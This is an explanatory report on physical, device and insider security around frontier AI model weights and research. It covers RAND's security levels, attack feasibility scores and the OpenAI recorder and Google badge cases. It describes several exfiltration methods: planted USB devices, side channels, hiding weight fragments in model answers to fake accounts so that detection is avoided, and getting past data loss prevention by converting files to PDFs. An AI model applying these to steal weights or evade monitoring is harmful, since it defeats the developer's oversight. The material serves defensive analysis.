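# Physical and device security around sensitive AI models

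## What is being protected, and why being nearby helps a thief

Physical and device security around AI models deals with people and objects that come close to the machines, such as an employee with a phone, a gadget left in a meeting room, a neighbour's server or a measuring probe. It is one branch of security at frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable models of their time. A physical attack requires a person or device in the room, in the building or next door, whereas a hacker on the internet can work from another continent.

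Anyone who gets that close can steal or sabotage. Theft copies information and usually leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Sabotage damages the machines or corrupts a model or its training data, and it can be cheap. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* mentions one attack that might cost $20,000 and shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI from hostile states, Thiergart (2025) argued that security still matters even if a rival country has already caught up, because of the risk of sabotage.

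Theft is still the main concern with models, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), analyses only theft and reports at least one case in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for resisting the strongest states. Its rules for constructing the building depend on whether a developer fears only the theft of models and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research.

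### Where the secrets sit

A developer's secrets are spread over a training cluster, an inference cluster and an office. A cluster is a large group of computers joined by a fast network so they can work on one task. Most of the calculation happens on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of AI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators and the storage zone holds the data. Outside users and data enter through the access zone, and administrators run the whole system from the management zone.

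The training cluster processes enormous datasets over weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Hardware fails often at this scale, so the cluster keeps saving checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. It therefore holds several versions of the weights, along with the training data and the code that implements the developer's methods.

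Inference means running a model to answer requests. An inference cluster holds the model's weights and the conversations it is processing in the memory beside its accelerators. Operators often also log requests and answers for security and auditing. A popular model needs many servers, and some may be in a data centre that another company runs. Each server usually has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson point out that this controller works independently of the server's operating system and can change how the server starts up.

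In the office, researchers write code, discuss results and look at charts of experiments that the company has not shared. Model weights may be there too. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to reduce this until they kept weights only in data centres.

### Four assets of very different size

Model weights are the largest of the four assets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the biggest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters (learned numbers). Whoever copies the weights avoids nearly all the expense of making them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief would need only computers and the model's architecture, the plan of how its calculations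 fit together. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Running the model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief could also remove the developer's safety training.

Encryption keys are far smaller than the weights they protect. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. A key in the widely used AES-256 standard is 32 bytes long. Developers can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that inference needs weights, inputs and outputs in readable form, because methods of calculating on encrypted data are still too slow. The key therefore has to reach the machine that runs the model at some point. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a system that releases the model key only to software whose identity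 it has verified. A key is useless without a copy of the encrypted file, but encrypted copies turn up in less protected places, such as backups and discarded drives. A thief who already has a copy needs only the 32-byte key to read the whole model.

Algorithmic secrets are knowledge of how a developer builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among them new architectures, training recipes and ways of cleaning data. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Algorithmic secrets are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They lack what the study calls a natural "size defense", since some fit into a few sentences. Participants in the study's workshop thought that even an idea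 as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Whether a stolen training method is worth more than stolen model weights depends on the thief. Anyone with enough hardware to run the weights can use them immediately. Using a training method takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, but a thief who has these can apply the method to every later model. A small criminal group would presumably prefer the weights, while a state with its own AI industry has reason to want both.

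User inputs and outputs are the text, images and files that customers send and the answers they receive. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives proprietary code and confidential business strategies as examples of what people entrust to the company's model. Theft of this data harms the customer first. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues add that it can also harm the developer, because a competitor can use a model's outputs to train an imitation. One conversation is a few kilobytes, but the logs of a large service can run to terabytes.

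### Size divided by rate

How long a theft takes depends on how much data has to leave and how fast it can go:

time = size / rate

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fills a file of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes now have, carries a billion bits each second, so the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Real file sizes vary with the number format. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives a size of 1.56 terabytes for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights its Chinese developer, Moonshot, has published for anyone to download. That is a little over half a byte per parameter, and the file would take about three and a half hours to transfer over the same connection.

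The formula gives very different results for the other assets. The table compares the gigabit line with a path of 100 bits per second, a rate that hidden signalling by sound or radio might provide.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, one trillion parameters at one byte | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | about 2,500 years |
| One encryption key | 32 bytes | under a millionth of a second | 2.6 seconds |
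| One page of notes on a training method | about 3,000 bytes | 24 millionths of a second | 4 minutes |
| Ten pages of a user's conversations | about 30,000 bytes | under a thousandth of a second | 40 minutes |

Slowness therefore protects the weights and hardly anything else. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte of data or read it out over the phone, and it is hard to get that much out of a data centre unnoticed. A developer can make theft harder still by limiting how much data may leave the building's network.

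A thief on the network can rarely use the full speed of the line, because a large and steady outflow attracts attention. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a theft would take for an attacker who has already broken into an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers to fake customers. The rate of theft is the data each user receives per day, multiplied by the number of fake accounts and by the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing on any given day, the attacker stays undetected for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a 100-day theft goes unnoticed about 37 per cent of the time, and a one-day theft 99 per cent of the time. Compressing the weights reduces the data to be sent, by the paper's estimate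 enough to shorten the theft from months to days.

Brown and colleagues assume that their attacker "is not a physical insider" who could load the weights onto a USB drive. A physical insider could copy a terabyte onto a pocket-sized drive in about 17 minutes, if the machine allows it and the drive can write one gigabyte per second. Carrying the drive out takes the same time however much data it holds, and network monitors would not detect it.

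### What nearness adds

An attacker on the internet can reach only what the owner has connected, directly or through other machines. Someone beside the computer can also plug devices into its ports. RAND points to a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The management controller also has its own connection, often to a separate network that defenders may watch less closely than the main one.

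An attacker who opens the case can get at the memory buses, the wiring that carries data between a processor and its memory. Data that was encrypted on disk may be readable on these wires unless the hardware encrypts it there too. Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* includes the rule that a computer no longer belongs to its owner once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. Chip makers have features meant to make this less true, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note that vendors of AI accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks they undertake to resist.

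A thief may not need to touch the machine. Working electronics draw varying amounts of power and give off faint radio waves and sound. An attacker who measures these side channels can sometimes infer what the chip is processing, including encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and adds that outside researchers can't easily check because chip designs are secret. In an office, information leaks in more ordinary ways, through screens that face windows or glass walls and through overheard conversations.

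Being nearby also helps a thief attack machines that are off the network altogether. An air gap, meaning that a system has no cable or radio connection to the outside, shuts out ordinary remote attackers. Data still has to get in and out, so somebody carries it on a drive or other removable medium. In the draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, the developer's most sensitive network is air-gapped, and the largest transfers from the systems that hold the weights travel on encrypted physical media. Much of the remaining risk then comes from the people who handle those media and from whatever else enters the facility.

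The feasibility of these attacks is less certain than that of ordinary hacking. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about digital break-ins, but their views on physical access, eavesdropping and side channels varied widely. One reason may be that few people outside intelligence services have used the more advanced methods, and those who have used them do not publish.

### Four routes in

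RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including armed break-in and military takeover. A thief who relies on being nearby rather than on force has four main routes, and may combine them in a single operation.

Phones, watches, laptops and storage drives enter and leave the building with their owners. A phone can photograph a screen or record a meeting, which is enough to capture many algorithmic secrets, and a thief can copy the weights onto a drive if a port accepts it. An outsider can also plant software on the phone of an honest employee, who then carries it into the building every day.

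Someone needs only one visit to leave behind a device that can listen or collect passwords for weeks. If the device has its own mobile connection, what it gathers never crosses the company's network. It can collect information for longer than a visitor with a phone can, but defenders also have longer to find it.

A thief can work through equipment that has a legitimate reason to be nearby, such as a neighbouring firm's wireless network or another customer's server in the same data centre, without having to pass the developer's guards. Guo and Tomlinson's list of the dangers of shared infrastructure includes side-channel attacks and data leaking between customers, for instance when an accelerator's memory still holds traces of the last customer's work.

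An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including technicians, guards and cleaners as well as researchers. Insiders can bring in a phone, plant a gadget or remember what was on a whiteboard. RAND's experts disagreed about much of physical security, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort.

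## RAND's security levels for model weights

The common scale for how well an AI developer protects its models runs from SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale and defined each security level by the attacker it should stop. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can probably hold off the third of five classes of attacker. The paper also suggests measures for each level, but as a rough guide, not a standard for certifying developers.

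Five of the six authors worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of the security company Irregular, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the work. Of the 32 experts they interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 worked on information security for national security agencies. Only 2 specialised in insider threats. The authors included an attack in their list of 38 if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several vouched for cases that are not public.

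### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and describes each by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers choosing easy targets |
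| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields | A year | $10 million | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations a leading state cares about most |

The budgets leave out what an attacker already owns, which for a state may be infrastructure built over decades. OC4 operations are routine for a leading state, which can run more than 100 a year. OC3 covers both insiders and crime syndicates. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same.

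SL1 to SL4 describe systems that can "likely" stop the matching class of attacker. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, where it is only plausible that the defences would defeat the majority of the operations a leading state cares about most.

### The physical attacks

For each attack, RAND estimated the chance that one operation by each class of attacker would succeed. Scores run from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent) in steps of 20 percentage points. Ten of the 38 attacks involve getting close to equipment or people, or reaching a machine that is off the network. The table also includes two ways of using people.

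| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving portable devices for staff to plug in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Access to company devices elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
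| Side channels, including radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by armed attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure of the site by soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a trained agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Leaving a USB stick in a car park or lift is the only physical attack on RAND's list that gives an amateur better than a one-in-five chance of success. It depends on an employee being curious enough to plug the stick in. RAND mentions an $80 stick that types commands by itself. The main precedent is Agent.btz, a malicious program that infected the US Department of Defense in 2008 through a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. The infection led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

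Direct access means physically reaching the machine, by breaking in, telling a plausible story or holding a job that allows entry to the room, even as a cleaner. Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, according to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device. Attackers can get the same data more easily from discarded drives that nobody has wiped.

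If the premises are secure, a thief can wait until someone takes a laptop or phone off site. States typically get their chance at border inspections or in hotel rooms. US border officers detained an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and pressed him to let them search his work phone. News outlets reported that someone was believed to have copied a US commerce secretary's laptop during a trip to China in 2007. Encrypting the drive helps, but an attacker who copies it can also hide a camera in the room to capture the password.

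Eavesdropping ranges from listening at the next table to tapping a cable, which could capture the weights themselves in transit. By 1947 the Soviet Union was using an infrared beam to pick up conversations from as far as 1,600 feet away. Lasers can do the same today, and the parts for a crude laser microphone cost a few dollars. Side channels carry much less data. Many experts told RAND that nobody could leak a whole model that way, so an attacker would more realistically use them to steal an encryption key or a password. The CIA once listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy. Academic researchers have since extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment.

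Attackers have long used USB sticks to infect air-gapped networks. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware built for this over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Air-gapped networks are also often less isolated than their owners believe. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the outside happened about 300 times a year on classified networks.

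Most of the other physical attacks require more skill or daring. Electronic locks and cameras are computers, so they can be hacked. Activists who hacked the camera company Verkada obtained live video from its customers' buildings. Attackers can extract secrets from tamper-resistant chips by freezing the memory or firing a laser at a transistor, but RAND thinks that probably only large organisations develop the expertise. Armed robbers overpowered the guard at a Chicago data centre and stole servers in the fourth break-in there in two years. During Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

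Recruiting an insider can replace most of this. RAND stresses that recruiters do not have to admit whom they work for. A recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that copying a file will help slow it down. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, acted out of opposition to US policy in Central America.

### What the scores can support

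All these numbers are expert judgements. RAND collected estimates, showed the experts a draft and held workshops to revise it. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Each score is a rough "center of mass" of their opinions. Opinions differed most on side channels, so a score of 2 there may combine the views of experts who thought the attack easy and experts who thought it nearly impossible.

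The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with basic security, so they don't estimate the risk to a frontier developer with guards and locked server rooms. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. If a theft needs two independent steps that each score 3, a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, the whole theft succeeds 16 to 36 per cent of the time. Real steps are seldom independent, since a thief who has bribed a guard will also find it easier to get into the server room. The scores also include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, which may be why armed break-in scores so low for criminals who are clearly capable of it.

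When RAND decides which measures belong at which level, it treats an attack that scores 1 as infeasible, which is generous to the defender. An attack with a 15 per cent chance of success scores 1, but five independent attempts would have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. Some of RAND's own precedents also fit the low scores badly. Activists got into the cameras, ordinary robbers raided the Chicago data centre and academics built the $3,000 listening kit, but RAND scores all three kinds of attack 1 for every attacker less capable than a state.

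The precedents don't solve this problem, because they are all successful attacks. They show that an attack is possible but not how often it fails, and they come from banks, embassies and military bases, not AI data centres. They also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public, which is one reason RAND thinks its scores may be too low.

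The scores do support a rough ranking, so a developer can reasonably worry about USB sticks and bribery before radio emissions. The table also shows what changes when the attacker is a state. Nine of the 38 attacks score 1 for the first three classes and higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another). Seven of those nine are physical attacks or ways of infiltrating an organisation. A company that has prepared only for criminals is therefore likely to have its biggest gaps in its buildings and hiring.

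### What each level adds

SL1 requires little more than basic security training for new staff and a normal cloud data centre with guards. The levels are cumulative, and the table lists the main physical, device and personnel measures that RAND adds at each level above SL1.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Guards, cameras and alarms; a log of visitors; badge readers | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines; searches for intruders, perhaps hourly | Guards and digital systems on every route; no entry for one or two people without further approval | Several armed guards at all times; nobody alone with the system |
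| Devices | Weights on servers, never on laptops; training about unknown USB devices and cables | Bug sweeps, perhaps monthly; USB ports closed to unapproved devices | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area | Close inspection of all equipment, perhaps weekly; physical removal or disabling of microphones, antennas and ports |
| Emissions and eavesdropping | – | – | No untrusted equipment in the room; no view through windows; no thin walls next to untrusted spaces | Added noise and time delays; protection equal to that for the most closely held US intelligence |
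| People | Regular security training; drills with fake phishing emails | Background checks; repeat screening every six months for staff with access | Checks like those on US nuclear weapons personnel; occasional integrity tests | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
| Sharing with others | Standard cloud service | No machines shared with other organisations | At least a separate room | A completely isolated network or specialised tamper-proof hardware |
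| Independent layers of defence | – | 2 | 4 | 8 |

RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 addresses them, mainly by limiting what staff can do with the weights. Most researchers would work through software that never shows them the file. At most 50 people could use the weights directly, in an isolated room where no electronic devices go in or out, and at most 20 could make copies. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others found such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

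SL3 does not prohibit phones outside such rooms. SL4 adds a general ban on devices near the weights and limits how much data the cables leaving the protected area can carry. RAND suggests capping a year's output at 5 per cent of the size of the weights, so that a full copy would take 20 years. It also warns that a compressed or partial copy might be good enough, and advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, which would cut the time to two years or less. Both measures are needed because someone could avoid the cable limit by carrying the data out on a drive.

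At SL5, the most protected network may release 50 gigabytes a month, including data on drives and paper, and several people must approve every transfer. A one-trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, and the cap allows 600 gigabytes a year, so over a year the protection would depend more on the reviewers than on the cap. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that it would probably require help from the national security community. The later draft SL5 standard is an attempt to work out the details.

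The lists of measures rest on the same kind of judgement as the scores, but do not always match the scores. Under RAND's basic rule, a defence belongs at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Planted USB devices score 2 even for amateurs, which would put a defence at SL1, yet the first measure aimed at them, staff training, appears at SL2. RAND said it also weighed other considerations. Nobody has tested whether a site with all the SL4 measures would stop an OC4 operation, and the experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some believed SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones matter most.

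### From the data centre to the office

RAND's first study covered only weights, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets in 2026, after a workshop in May 2025 and further consultation with 20 experts. They list 44 attacks, of which six are new. The new ones are shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen from behind), surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, attacks involving former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, and tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

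Watching and listening matter more for stealing algorithmic secrets than for stealing weights because the secrets are so small. One overheard explanation may give away a whole training method. A hidden microphone helps a thief who wants weights mainly by picking up a password or something to blackmail an employee with. The experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including tricking employees and exploiting people who have left the company. Unlike the earlier ratings, these came from yes-or-no answers, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows broad agreement that an attack is feasible, not a high chance that it works.

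The protected area therefore has to extend from the server room to every place where people discuss or display research. At the third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add clear desks, protection against surveillance through windows and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. The fourth level would make part of the office resemble a secure government facility, with soundproof rooms, shielding against radio signals and no wireless internet. Staff may not bring outside devices into sensitive research areas, and they go through screening when they leave. Some rules also apply outside work, such as limits on foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships. At the fifth level, nobody works on the secrets remotely, and the developer may provide living quarters on site.

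The main defence at the upper levels is to divide up knowledge so that no employee has all of it. This hinders research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. A developer can choose different levels for different assets, such as level four for its weights and level two for its research. Its office would then be much easier to steal from than its data centre, which makes sense only if the developer thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

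The experts disagreed about whether soundproofing and radio shielding justify their cost. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it, but most with an intelligence background thought such measures were essential against states. The intelligence group has probably seen more of these attacks, but it has also worked in places where secrecy comes first and staff expect to leave their phones at the door. AI companies recruit from universities and technology firms, where people are used to talking freely about their work.

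## Employees with access to the building: the OpenAI recorder and the Google badge

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. He has not stood trial and is presumed innocent. The main public source is the criminal complaint, which gives the FBI's grounds for the arrest. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises it.

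According to the complaint, people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. An hour of talk is about 9,000 words, or 50 kilobytes of text, so size would not have been an obstacle to stealing it, as it is with model weights.

### From the first questions to the arrest

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI in July 2025. The FBI alleges that between 17 August and 16 September 2026 he asked an AI productivity tool about the company's buildings, the size and calendars of its meeting rooms, and where executives and outside partners met. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026), which draws on the BBC's reporting, quotes one of the questions: "can you list today's meeting in this room".

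The complaint also describes a chatbot account that the FBI associates with Alfozan's spouse but that shared several identifiers with his own. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used it to ask about building, hiding and remotely accessing a recorder. The questions on 27 and 28 September allegedly concerned the device that OpenAI later found, including the unique number of its network hardware.

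OpenAI believes the recorder was placed in the conference room on about 28 September, when the room had no camera. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to enter it. After the recorder was found, OpenAI put a camera in the room. The FBI says this camera filmed Alfozan on 5 October walking in and checking behind the television. The same day, he allegedly left a bag unattended in a different room. Security staff opened the bag and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

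A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the 5 October footage as showing Alfozan planting the device. The caption is wrong if the complaint's dates are correct, because OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier. The footage would instead show someone checking a place where a recorder had been.

The questions about the device's unique number are probably the strongest evidence, since they came before OpenAI found the device. But they only link it to an account, which a household can share. The bag links a similar recorder to Alfozan more directly. William Pernik, one of his lawyers, told the BBC that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character" and that the defence would investigate who was responsible.

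### One charge and two bail rulings

Prosecutors have brought a single charge, using or "endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Because the charge covers attempts, it does not seem to depend on what the recorder captured. The device's contents were still unknown in mid-October, when The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room* described the stored data as encrypted and inaccessible.

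Officials' public statements go beyond the complaint. FBI Director Kash Patel spoke of an effort to capture conversations about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the arrest to foreign threats. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. In a later filing, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that more charges might follow.

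The main question at the first bail hearing, on 19 October, was whether Alfozan would flee to Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to fly out the day after the arrest. The defence replied that Alfozan had bought the family one-way tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly planted the recorder, because they planned to spend his paternity leave there. He also had an interview for US citizenship the following month. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court and held him without bail.

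On 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half and three friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government.

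The defence argued in its motion that prosecutors admitted to having "found no new evidence to support the theory" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) also reports the prosecutors' reply that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was complete. Six weeks without new evidence helps the defence a little, but it would help more if investigators had been able to read the recorder's memory. The bail ruling decides only whether Alfozan is likely to return to court.

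The next day, prosecutors asked a judge to revoke Alfozan's release, citing, among other things, his extensive communications with Saudi officials. He was free on bond before the hearing, scheduled for the afternoon of 3 December, and his lawyer said he had complied with every condition, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

### Which controls worked at OpenAI

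OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone planted it, which is fast. RAND suggests bug sweeps perhaps once a month at SL3, and a monthly sweep has only about a 7 per cent chance of falling within two days of a device being planted on a random day. OpenAI either sweeps for bugs more often than that or was lucky.

Control of the room was weaker. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no permission to enter but walked in on 5 October. By then OpenAI knew about the recorder and may have left the door as it was to see who came back. It had no such reason to leave the room open in late September, when somebody got in and had enough time alone to reach behind the television. If that person was an engineer without permission, the door did not enforce the restriction.

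A camera would have shown who planted the device, but a camera inside an executive meeting room also records whiteboards and screens, so an intruder who hacks it learns more than they would from a microphone. A camera outside the room, pointed at the door, avoids most of that risk and still records who goes in and when. That is nearly all an investigator needs if the room is otherwise empty.

The television gave the recorder a hiding place and probably a power supply, since USB ports normally provide electricity. RAND's advice to close USB ports to unapproved devices is about protecting model weights, and a company could apply it to every computer that handles them but forget the televisions. Blocking data through software might not help, because the port could still supply power, but a physical cover would. Someone could still tape a battery-powered recorder under the table, though it would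 eventually run down or need another visit.

The productivity tool's logs helped the FBI reconstruct events, but there is no sign that they raised an alarm beforehand. The last alleged question came 12 days before the recorder was placed. An alarm for such questions would be difficult to tune because employees routinely ask where meetings are. Suppose a company of 5,000 people has one spy, and its alarm catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people, so a flagged employee would have a less than 2 per cent chance of being the spy. The company could instead limit the tool's answers to rooms and calendars that the person asking is already allowed to see, which doesn't require guessing at motives.

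OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out where the device came from and which employee had planted it. If that account is right, the company had enough information to identify a suspect within days of learning about the device. OpenAI also says it has evidence that the employee meant to place more recorders in sensitive parts of its offices.

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It did not address conversations the recorder may have picked up in the meeting room, which could include explanations of research not yet in any file. As long as the recorder's memory stays encrypted, OpenAI may have to assume that two days of meetings in that room are compromised.

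### Linwei Ding and the borrowed badge

At Google, the engineer Linwei Ding took files over the network and used his supposed presence in the building only as an alibi. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The first indictment, from March 2024, had charged only four counts of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes that indictment's allegations.

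Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The secrets concerned the data centres, including the software that divides work among thousands of chips. They did not include model weights, but they would be useful to a company building its own training cluster.

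Ding allegedly uploaded the 500 files over almost a year, an average of fewer than two a day. Google had data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network. Ding allegedly got around it by copying the contents of files into a notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Software that recognises a document by its name, format or origin can miss the same text in a new file.

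According to the indictment, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer three weeks after the first upload. He spent five months in China from late October 2022 and took part in meetings there to raise money for the startup. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

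According to the indictment, Ding let another Google employee scan his badge at the entrance to a Google building in December 2023, so that he appeared to be working in the United States while he was in China. The last alleged upload had taken place seven months earlier, so better control of the entrance would not have prevented the uploads. It might have exposed his absence and his second job sooner.

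### What badge and camera records prove

A badge reader records which badge was at which door, and when. Investigators usually want to know who was there, and inferring that from the badge requires assumptions that an insider can violate. Other records also have gaps.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Badge reader | A badge opened a door | Who held the badge, who else walked through, how long they stayed |
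| Camera in a corridor | A person passed by | What the person did out of view |
| Camera in a room | What a person did there | Anything before someone installed it |
| Log of a search tool | An account asked a question | Who was typing, and why |

An empty badge log for a restricted room does not show that the room was empty, because someone who follows a colleague through an open door leaves no trace in the log. Where a building has readers only on the way in, the log also does not show whether someone stayed for five minutes or all night.

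Companies can make a badge harder to lend by also requiring a fingerprint or a code. A fingerprint is much harder to share than a code, which an employee can simply tell a friend, but a willing colleague can still hold the door. Ding allegedly had such a colleague. Security systems that stop strangers often work poorly against two employees who cooperate.

Comparing records is cheaper and often more revealing. If a badge opens a door in California while its owner's laptop connects from Beijing, one of the two records is misleading, and the mismatch is worth investigating before anyone knows which. Similarly, a guard or a program can compare the face on an entrance camera with the photograph on file. Both checks work only if somebody runs them routinely. They also put staff under constant surveillance, though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong, and some researchers may prefer to work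 elsewhere.

Even a perfect record of movements is little help in identifying a spy who is allowed to be in the building. Engineers enter their own office every day, so a spy's log looks like anyone else's. The footage of Alfozan near the conference room is evidence only because he allegedly had no business there, and it is weak evidence because people walk past meeting rooms constantly. Dividing a building into areas with separate permissions makes the records more informative, because more movements then break a rule. However, researchers then have to ask for access to places they used to enter freely.

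### People who work for the building

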